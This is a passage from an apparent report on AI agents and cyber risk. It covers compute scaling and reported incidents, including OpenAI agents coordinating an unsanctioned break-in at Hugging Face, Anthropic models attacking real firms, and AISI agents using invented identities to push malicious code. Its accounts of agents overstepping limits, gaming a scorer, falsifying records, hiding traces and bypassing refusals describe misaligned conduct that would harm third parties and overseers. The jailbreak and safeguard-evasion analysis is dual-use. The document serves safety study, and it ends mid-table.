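An attacker can also spend more on each try. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. As on AISI's smaller tasks, performance rose with the logarithm of the token budget and did not plateau. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent.

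*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds that performance levels off beyond some number of tokens in every period it examines, although that number has grown over time. This differs from AISI's finding, but both can be true because AISI may have stopped adding tokens before its models reached their limit.

The Decoder reports that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running an exploit, and hardly help when feedback is slow or missing. On a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within the standard token budget. A larger budget should therefore help an agent more with breaking into a machine than with judging whether a security team has noticed.

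Spending more on computing power at run time can partly make up for a weaker model. MIRI estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computing power of another needs about 25 times as much at run time to reach the same score. This substitution works least well on long, hard tasks, such as a full network intrusion, where larger models get more out of each token.

### Who has the computing power

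Running more copies of an AI system and generating more tokens both require chips, and the supply is growing fast. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, published by Epoch AI in November 2026, estimates that the amount of agent work all the AI chips sold so far could do grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing speed grew only 2.6-fold. The two differ because an agent must keep a long record of its past steps in memory, so the amount of work a chip can do depends on the size and speed of its memory as well as its computing speed.

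*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian account of the estimate, reports that the total computing capacity of AI chips grew by a factor of 4.6 in the year to the second quarter of 2026, with a 90 per cent range of 4.2 to 5.1. These figures are for theoretical capacity, and when Epoch AI tested one chip on a real model, the chip delivered about half the predicted output. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow, because Nvidia's latest generation of chips brought an unusually large jump that the next is unlikely to repeat.

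Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the chips shipped from 2025 to 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents at once, counting each uninterrupted session of one of the best models as an agent. Stewart gives the range as 30 to 170 million. Our thousand attackers would use at most one part in 30,000 of that capacity. A million would use between 0.6 and 3.3 per cent, which would be very hard to hide.

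Legitimate customers want the same chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated in May that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply about 3.4-fold, and it forecast that the price of the most capable models would rise. This is consistent with the steep fall in prices that Stewart reports, because the price of last year's performance can fall sharply while the newest model becomes more expensive. A criminal who can make do with last year's performance pays the falling price.

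Attackers are probably limited more by their access to computing power than by the total supply. Five companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and a company that rents out chips or models can watch for abuse and close accounts. Saxe thinks attackers can do without these companies, since a machine that fits in a bedroom can already run a model fairly close to the best. A provider couldn't monitor such a machine, but the machine could run far fewer copies of a model than a data centre could.

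### What one copy learns

A thousand AI agents with one owner can divide the software between them and share what they find, so when one finds a flaw, the rest can use it within minutes. The same number of human hackers working separately waste a lot of effort searching the same software and repeating each other's mistakes, and they keep their best finds secret because a rival could use or sell them.

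Copies of an agent don't automatically share what they learn. A model does not normally change while it is in use, so an agent has to write down what it has learned. The scaffold then has to pass that note to the other copies, which spreads mistakes as easily as correct information.

The main effect is on cost, because the system's owner pays once to find a flaw and can then exploit it on every machine that has it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which the model GLM 5.3 built working exploits for six versions of Firefox, a browser with over 200 million users, at about $1,000 per version. Using one of those exploits on 1,000 victims would add about a dollar to the cost of attacking each one.

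In the same example, differences between targets limit the saving, because the attacker needs to know which version a victim runs and may need a new exploit for the next victim. Pooling also has a weakness, because if every copy relies on one flaw, a single defender who catches and reports the exploit can prompt a patch that stops them all. Separate hackers using separate methods would be harder to shut out all at once.

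### Responders who need hours

Security teams have spent 25 years building software that flags suspicious activity, but a person usually has to follow up on each alert. Saxe says that even the largest technology companies have only dozens or scores of people doing this. A well-staffed team still has time to stop one 15-hour attack, but perhaps not many at once.

Most companies share emergency response teams through a security firm, because few have enough break-ins to justify a team of their own. A firm with 20 teams, each needing eight hours to contain an intrusion, could help 20 victims in a working day. If 1,000 customers called on the same morning, the last would wait more than two weeks, even with the teams working around the clock.

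Warnings would also arrive too late for most victims. When a human gang attacks its victims one by one over several months, the first company to notice can report the gang's methods, and later targets can block those methods. If all the attacks start together, a warning that takes a day to write and distribute reaches most victims after the intruder has finished.

If an attacker strikes all his targets at once, however, his agents can't learn from earlier attacks, so a mistake in the plan is repeated at every target. Attacking a few networks first would let the agents improve, but it would also warn defenders. The attacker could rehearse on simulated networks first, but that helps only to the extent that they resemble the real ones.

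## Attacks on real organisations that nobody ordered

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to attack it. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Anthropic then found three smaller cases in its own records, AISI discovered another case a few days after it began, and in September Australia's prime minister announced that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website. These cases prove that agents will sometimes attack without being told to, but it is much harder to establish how often they do so and why.

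### What happened at Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a collection of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to retrieve a hidden string from a program by exploiting only one specified vulnerability. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it ran the tasks in a closed environment, without the filters on its public models, to measure everything the models could do. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could download software packages from an internal store. On 8 July, some of them reached the internet through that store.

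On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face credentials exposed online. Early the next morning an agent made a Hugging Face server disclose confidential information, and that afternoon another ran its own commands on a server. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrative access to several groups of machines. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of the company's servers, copied four private code repositories and collected credentials for its internal network and messaging platform. Hugging Face then locked them out. In its first public statement, on 16 July, the company described "tens of thousands of automated actions" (quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, 2026).

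OpenAI describes the systems its agents attacked as hardened. The agents had to find new vulnerabilities, and they faced human defenders, who are absent from most tests. But the agents started with valid credentials, and many had stopped running before the defenders acted. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something external ended their runs. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

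The 2023 formula for attack calendar time came with examples of agents attacking without their operator's knowledge. These examples had 10 or 100 copies, each spending at most 1 per cent of its actions on the attack. There were about 700 OpenAI agents, and on the afternoon of 11 July roughly 60 per cent of the messages and files on their shared message board concerned Hugging Face. Messages are only a rough substitute for actions, but the figures in the examples look far too low for agents that recruit one another.

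### How the agents came to cooperate

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. But they shared the package store, and one agent discovered that it could leave notes there for others. It had concluded that its task was impossible, so it asked for ideas. Within three hours 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

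The agents soon divided up the work. One with a large budget gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others recruited volunteers for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteers' own tasks but teach the group something. When the first attack on a Hugging Face server worked, hundreds of agents dropped their other projects, and more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board in that period joined in. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached even with much more time. That is some evidence against Naam's view that extra agents mainly add speed.

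The agents probably learned to cooperate during training. OpenAI trains its models to exchange messages through an official tool, and its investigators found that agents had sometimes improvised their own channel when the tool was switched off. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed fairly flat, but the rate of more serious ones, such as those passing on data that another agent should not have had, rose sharply.

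### What they wanted

The agents were trying to pass their test. OpenAI stresses that they were looking for solutions to steal, but Wijk and colleagues found that a less direct aim was more common. They had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, while about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts.

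The agents had worked out how to calculate the hidden string for any task. They did not submit it because they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject a string obtained in the wrong way. Their attempts to get round this check led to the serious break-in at Hugging Face. Some agents also falsified small parts of their records while testing ways to fool the scorer. But OpenAI apparently never used such a check, so an agent could have scored full marks by handing in the string it had calculated.

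Judging by their written reasoning, the agents almost certainly knew the attack was out of bounds. One acknowledged this, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another agent refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered that manipulation of a real person. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

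The evidence on why the agents attacked is weaker than the evidence on what they did. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices and could not run the main model, which powered about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI had trained this unreleased model to be persistent. The investigators also had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Sol had powered the other 5 per cent of the agents, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

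### Tasks that no model had solved

ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 (22 per cent) that no model had ever answered correctly. Yet 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Tasks that no model has solved may still be solvable. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets can't be exploited through the specified vulnerability, but only 22 per cent remain unsolved. Either the estimate is too high or models have completed some of those tasks another way.

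Impossible tasks explain well why agents started looking for a way out, but not everything that followed. If OpenAI spread the tasks evenly over 20,000 agents, about 4,400 agents had an unsolved task, well over three times as many as ever used the message board. The longer OpenAI let an agent work, the more likely the agent was to probe its surroundings and find the other agents. Persistence makes an agent useful for hard work, but it also gives the agent more chances to try something forbidden.

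This also happens outside hacking tests. In May, OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet to complete, without noticing that the agent could not open the documents it needed. The agent tried to break through the package store to get them. Many office tasks present similar obstacles, such as dead links and files that someone forgot to share.

### Warnings before and after

OpenAI had several chances to stop the attack. Agents were leaving each other notes by mid-May, and around 26 May an internal team saw one using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alarm led security staff to an ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. A week later the agents' activity overwhelmed the package store, and responders discovered that agents had taken administrative control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, closed the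 route the agents had used and restarted the tests on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet the next day.

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's statement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet suspect its own agents. Two days later, an alarm went off because agents, some of them running on a model from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, were attacking OpenAI's research systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had saved. On 20 July, nine days after the first agent ran commands on a Hugging Face server, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in.

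OpenAI has since installed monitoring that checks agents' written reasoning, and says this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI is judging with hindsight, about a kind of attack it now knows to look for.

### Anthropic's open connection

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models, told to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden string, broke into three real organisations instead. Their instructions stated that everything was a simulation and that they had no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment, some machines had a live internet connection that neither company knew about. The models could therefore reach the internet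 without breaking out of the test environment.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. It eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but that never made it stop.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company. It had reasoned early on that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

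An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the machine had nothing to do with the exercise and was therefore a real target.

The models got in through weak passwords and other basic security flaws rather than sophisticated hacking, and the two victims that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the match between what a model pursues and what its developers intend). That seems fair for the research model, which acted on a false belief and stopped when it discovered the error, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which carried on after realising its mistake. The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic acknowledges that three incidents in three different tests are too few to establish a trend.

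### Six runs out of how many?

Anthropic found these incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, in six of which a model attacked a real organisation. That rate, about one in 23,500, is very weak evidence of how the models behave when they have the chance to attack.

The 141,006 runs are those in which Claude "could have obtained internet access", but Anthropic has not said how many had a working connection. A run without one could not have harmed an outside organisation, whatever the model was inclined to do, so counting it makes the model look safer than it is. The rate would be one in 1,000 if 6,000 runs had an open connection, and one in 100 if only 600 did.

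Even those figures might be too low. A model that easily reaches its fictional target has little reason to look for other targets, and in two of the three incidents the model had failed to reach the fictional one. Nobody has published the rate that matters for other settings, which is the number of attacks divided by the number of runs in which the model had both a way to reach real systems and a reason to do so.

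### Invented people in AISI's test

AISI's incident provides a denominator closer to the right one for calculating how often this happens, because the institute had deliberately given every agent internet access. In late July it ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks, with the developers' cyber filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across ten runs.

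| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 overstepped in about one run in five. The runs influenced one another, so this rate is not a reliable estimate of its general behaviour. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, and later agents found and used accounts the first agent had set up. AISI traces most of the actions to a single sustained effort.

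In that effort, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. It has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

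The set-up was partly to blame. Faulty instructions led some agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, and nobody had told them to leave real people alone. But AISI found the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

### Government websites

The Australian case began with a research task rather than a hacking exercise. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines on 18 June when it tried to use a portal for statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The portal refused it access. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that the agent then got round the refusal and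 opened files that were not public. Whiteman, Gold and Saltman's *‘Extreme concern’ over first known AI hack of a government system* reports that, according to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, the agent also wrote files to the database.

The damage appears to have been small. The portal holds aggregate statistics, and neither OpenAI nor the government has found that the agent saw patient records. Albanese said the agent's activity might also have affected three other Australian systems, but officials cited by BOL News said it had only used public information there, with authorisation. OpenAI learned of the breach in August. It told Australia on 10 September, 12 weeks after the breach, by writing to a general mailbox.

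Reports about American websites deserve more caution. DiMolfetta (2026), in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*, used the language of a break-in, while Associated Press' *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026) said only that agents had interacted unexpectedly with the sites. The milder wording fits the known facts better. SlashGear's *ChatGPT Goes Rogue* reports that the census and financial data were already public, and that agents tried and failed to get data from the Education Department's civil rights office. It also suggests that stories about uncontrollable agents make OpenAI's technology look more impressive to investors. That is a reason to check the company's claims, but it hardly explains the Australian case, which the victim's government announced and complained about.

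A forensics firm, Asymmetric Security, later traced the agents' activity on 55 government and institutional websites. The firm could not tell whether the agents had deliberately hidden their traces or had worked around the limits of a test, so Yeni Şafak's headline, *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites*, is stronger than the firm's conclusion.

The Tribune's *In world’s 1st, AI agent hacks Australian health portal* reports that Google and Meta have also disclosed incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. That count combines break-ins with ordinary cheating, and it can't be turned into a rate because it has no denominator.

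### Do newer models behave better?

Tests of how likely models are to attack without permission have produced conflicting results. In an OpenAI test, models could reach decoy targets that they had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 per cent of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in none. In AISI's simulations, however, Astra made more unsanctioned supply-chain attacks than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that the victim will later install, as in the SolarWinds operation.

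Both results can be true. A decoy test measures whether a model stays within a limit that somebody thought to set, and OpenAI had good reason to train for that after July, but a supply-chain attack goes through a third party that the instructions may never mention. Astra is also a much better hacker than Sol. It may attempt attacks that Sol lacked the skill to begin, so more attempts would not necessarily mean that it is more willing. Still, AISI's result is probably the better guide to situations that nobody foresaw, which is where most unordered attacks arise.

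Seeing no attempts in a test does not prove that a model never makes them. If OpenAI had run the decoy test 100 times, it could have seen no attempts from a model that misbehaves in 2 or 3 per cent of runs.

How often a model attacks real systems depends at least as much on the conditions it runs under as on the model itself. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and scaffold from its public products. As an illustration, if a 100-fold reduction applied to Sol's 56 per cent, about one run in 180 would still go wrong, or more than 100 agents in a batch of 20,000. At Hugging Face, one agent's request for help was enough to start a message board that drew in 1,200 agents.

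### Careless set-up or misaligned goals

On one reading, people caused these incidents by setting up tests badly. They gave models impossible tasks, told them that real systems were simulated, left connections open and ignored alarms. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University says in BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* that such incidents are preventable. OpenAI could have asked the agent to look for holes in its enclosure before putting it inside, or had another AI read its output. Most of the models also ran without the safeguards that customers get.

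The other reading is that the models have learned to pursue a goal without regard for limits. OpenAI's investigation supports this. In one training task, an agent was supposed to rebuild a hidden program but instead broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it. The automated grader rewarded it, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that both cheating and attempts by models to exploit their environment became more common over the training that produced the main model in the Hugging Face attack. For this reason, researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security alone will prevent a repeat. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one.

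The term "misaligned goals" can suggest more than the evidence supports. None of these agents is known to have sought power or money for its own sake, or to have intended to hurt anyone. They were trying to finish a task, and some were trying to help other agents finish theirs. This makes little difference to a company whose servers they have taken over.

The two readings are compatible, because a bad set-up gives the model an opportunity and its training affects how it responds. Opus 4.7 and the research model both reached real companies through the same kind of mistake, but only one stopped. The set-up explains most of the difference between a harmless test and a dangerous one, but it can't explain why an agent looking up medicine spending would get around a refusal. Careless set-up is also a worrying explanation, because OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI employ specialists who knew they were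 testing dangerous abilities, and most organisations that now use agents have nobody comparable.

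## Who can use the capability: safeguards, restricted release and open models

Most of the models that attacked without orders ran without the usual safeguards. A customer who asks the same models to break into a company has to get past several barriers. These barriers work only while the developer controls the model, so how much they reduce the risk depends largely on how soon attackers can get an equally capable model that no developer controls.

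### From refusals to vetted customers

Before releasing a model, the developer trains it to refuse harmful requests. This is unusually difficult for hacking, because an honest request and a harmful one may be identical. For example, a company's own security tester and a thief both want to know whether a server can be broken into.

Developers therefore add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests or answers that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company set them for Claude Fable 5, the public version of its strongest model at the time. The classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as one to build a chain of exploits. They also block ambiguous requests, such as one to find vulnerabilities, and some that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this last group the safety margin. If the margin is wide,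 a user who tricks the classifier usually gets only something harmless, but honest users get more refusals. An older model answers the requests to Fable 5 that the classifiers block.

Developers can check the customer as well as the request. OpenAI refuses requests more strictly from accounts it considers risky and monitors more of their activity together, which helps it catch attackers who divide a job into pieces that each look innocent. For Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

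These checks are weaker if attackers can easily replace a banned account. Threat researchers at Google Cloud report that attackers now register accounts automatically and get anonymous access through professional intermediaries. Others steal access. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) describes a campaign Amazon observed in which attackers used stolen keys to AI services to run the AI that searched for more keys.

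The strictest barrier is vetted access, which limits a model's most dangerous abilities to people the developer has approved. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue and Anthropic's Project Glasswing are vetted-access schemes meant for defenders, whose work the ordinary safeguards often block. Approved accounts have fewer restrictions, so they are more valuable to steal.

### What a refusal rate leaves out

In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent of requests for forbidden help with hacking, and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent. The share that got through fell from 41 to 8.5 per cent.

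But an attacker can try more than once. If each jailbreak attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, ten attempts would give a 59 per cent chance of at least one success. Jailbreak attempts, like break-in attempts, are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may have a better chance than this. An attacker who finds a method that works can also reuse it until the developer notices.

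The rate also depends on which jailbreaks OpenAI put in the set, and a set of well-known tricks would produce a higher rate. All failures count equally, whether the model explained a textbook idea or wrote a working exploit. OpenAI presents the figure as a result of training the model itself, so classifiers and account checks may stop some of the remaining 8.5 per cent. The rate also leaves out honest requests, so a useless model that refused everything would score 100 per cent.

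How much a jailbreak unlocks often matters more than how frequently it works. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which reach only into the safety margin, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one dangerous behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of them. Anthropic, government bodies and private companies spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its release, and by the end of June nobody had found a universal jailbreak. But Anthropic expects someone to find one eventually, and suspects that no developer can currently prevent all jailbreaks.

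Anthropic is drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would rate a jailbreak on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. These scores would be more informative than a refusal rate, although companies would often be scoring their own products.

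### OpenAI's Critical threshold

Since safeguards sometimes fail, developers also tie release to how capable a model is. OpenAI does this through its Preparedness Framework, a policy it first published in December 2023. In February 2026 it released the first model that it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. The next level, "Critical", applies to a model that meets either of two conditions:

- It can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels", and can do this for "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention".
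- It can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when a person gives it "only a high level desired goal".

A model could therefore be Critical because it is very good at finding flaws, even if it is poor at planning a whole attack.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI had concluded this the night before. Without waiting to be certain, it began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training, and paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. After more tests, including the attacks on a browser and an operating system, OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra was the first model to reach that level.

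OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It had already paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and it held back one large training run until 28 August. It then judged the safeguards good enough for release. A small group of testers would get the most advanced hacking abilities first, followed by Daybreak Blue customers. OpenAI warned everyone else to expect the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work.

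The obvious objection is that OpenAI wrote the threshold, tested the model against it and decided which safeguards were sufficient. It promised to involve government agencies and selected safety organisations in testing, but it kept the decision to release. A sceptic might add that a "Critical" rating is a weak barrier if it delays a product by only a few weeks. Still, a threshold that allows release has an advantage. If crossing it meant permanently shelving a model, the company would have a strong incentive to conclude that its models fell just short.

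### The suspension of Fable

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. It restricted Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. Anyone who could remove all of Fable's safeguards would in effect have Mythos, so a report of a way around them was bound to worry the government.

Three days later, Anthropic received an order to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

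The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If those tests were sound, the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not already get from other models.

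About 100 security specialists also objected in an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, according to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*. The letter had nearly 150 signatures by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders for no good reason. They also argued that people could get the same results from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or the Chinese model Kimi 2.7, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026).

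These two complaints seem to conflict, since defenders lose little if other models are just as good, but they are easier to reconcile when applied to each product separately. Other models could match the behaviour in Amazon's report but not everything Mythos could do, so Glasswing partners lost a tool they could not easily replace. Fable was a smaller loss for security work because its safeguards blocked so much of that work that specialists joked about the safeguards on launch day, according to the letter itself.

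The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, defended putting national security first and wrote that some things were "more important than revenue cycles, clickbait, and pre-IPO valuation". That does not answer the technical objection. A better defence would be that a harmless bypass may be an early sign of a harmful one, and that a government with little information should stop first and investigate afterwards. Anthropic replied that if governments applied this standard to everyone, no developer could release a leading model, because all safeguards have some narrow weakness. It accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that the administration had already put Anthropic on a supplier blacklist after the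 company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

The US government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls four days later. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also interrupted routine programming more often. Fable returned on 1 July. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

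Schneier thought such orders would only delay the problem. In remarks quoted in Berkman Klein Center's *Anthropic Fable saga proves we have opened AI Pandora's box* (2026), he estimated that other leading developers were at most a few months behind Anthropic and open models less than a year behind. A delay may still be useful if defenders use it to fix their systems, but how useful depends on how far behind the open models are.

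### Why open-weight models change the problem

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, alter and run privately. This benefits users such as organisations that want to keep their data private and researchers who study safety. But classifiers, monitoring and account bans depend on the developer running the model for its users. People who run it on their own machines can leave out these safeguards, and can often undo the refusal training too. The developer cannot recall the model once people have copied it.

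AISI estimated how long open models take to catch up with closed ones by comparing their results on 70 short hacking tasks. The easiest 18 suit someone with a general technical background, and the hardest 8 would normally need more than ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI then looked for older closed models with results similar to the open models' and counted the months between their release dates.

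The best open model AISI tested, GLM-5.2, came out in June 2026 and did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On the longer simulated attacks, it was closer to Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI gives less weight to these attacks because it has fewer of them, although they are closer to what an attacker does. From these comparisons, AISI estimates that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Safeguards hardly interfered with the tests, which AISI completed even though the other open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task.

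Open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a simulated attack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last figure is slightly misleading, because DeepSeek's model did not get as far in the attack. A fairer comparison uses only the short tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time. These cost $12.50 each with Opus 4.5 and 28 cents each with DeepSeek V4-Pro, about 45 times less.

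The time open models took to catch up with leading models in the past may not predict how long they will take in future. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large advances in April 2026, and AISI warned that its results did not show how quickly open models would match them. According to Help Net Security, the NCSC's Peter Haigh nevertheless expects open models with hacking skills comparable to Astra's to appear during 2027. He cited a lag of four to six months, slightly shorter than AISI's published range.

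A lag of four to seven months from September 2026, when OpenAI rated Astra Critical, would put open models at that level between January and April 2027. Even a ten-month lag, the longest in AISI's 2025 measurements, would mean July. "During 2027" therefore allows for open developers being much slower than they have been recently. Stamos expected a shorter wait, telling NPR after the Hugging Face attack, in a story BTPM carried, that ransomware gangs, activists and states would have that level of ability "in a matter of months".

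Running a large model takes expensive hardware, or a provider willing to rent it without checking how it will be used. An open model as good as Astra would therefore not make every criminal as dangerous as OpenAI's test team, which could run 64 copies for 41 hours. But the attacks so far have shown that most criminals don't need a model nearly as capable as Astra.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

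The Chinese campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is still the clearest public example of a state-backed group handing most of an operation to an AI. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002. Its targets included large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and some of the intrusions succeeded, according to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*.

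Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* explains that people chose the targets and approved the removal of stolen data. The group got past the safeguards largely by persuading Claude that the work was for a legitimate security company testing its clients' defences. Claude had no way to check the story, so becoming better at recognising hacking would not remove this weakness in refusal training.

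The percentage measures how much work the AI did, not how much the attack depended on its judgement. Choosing a victim may take a person five minutes and still be the most important decision in the operation. The Congressional Research Service notes that some researchers doubt the campaign was as autonomous or as successful as Anthropic reported.

Anthropic could reconstruct the attack because the group had used its service. When attackers run an open model themselves, no developer has a record of their requests, so investigators must rely on evidence from the victims' networks and any of the attackers' machines they can reach.

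### ARTEX and the attacks of 2026

In July 2026 a developer calling himself Autumn-27 published ARTEX, a free tool for testing a network's security with AI. It is a scaffold with no model of its own. According to *ARTEX explained* (Shivam, 2026), an operator names a target and a goal in ordinary language, and ARTEX divides the job among several agents. The agents use existing security tools to look for weaknesses and try to exploit them. The operator can follow the work on a dashboard and step in.

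Attackers were using ARTEX, an AI-driven pentesting framework, by August. On 13 November the FBI warned that some intrusions had taken under three hours from the choice of target to privileged access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026). iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) describes the main known cases.

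| Attackers | Targets | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-0940, a China-aligned group | More than 2,250 customers' Microsoft 365 systems, reached through the software company ConnectWise | At least 162 compromised |
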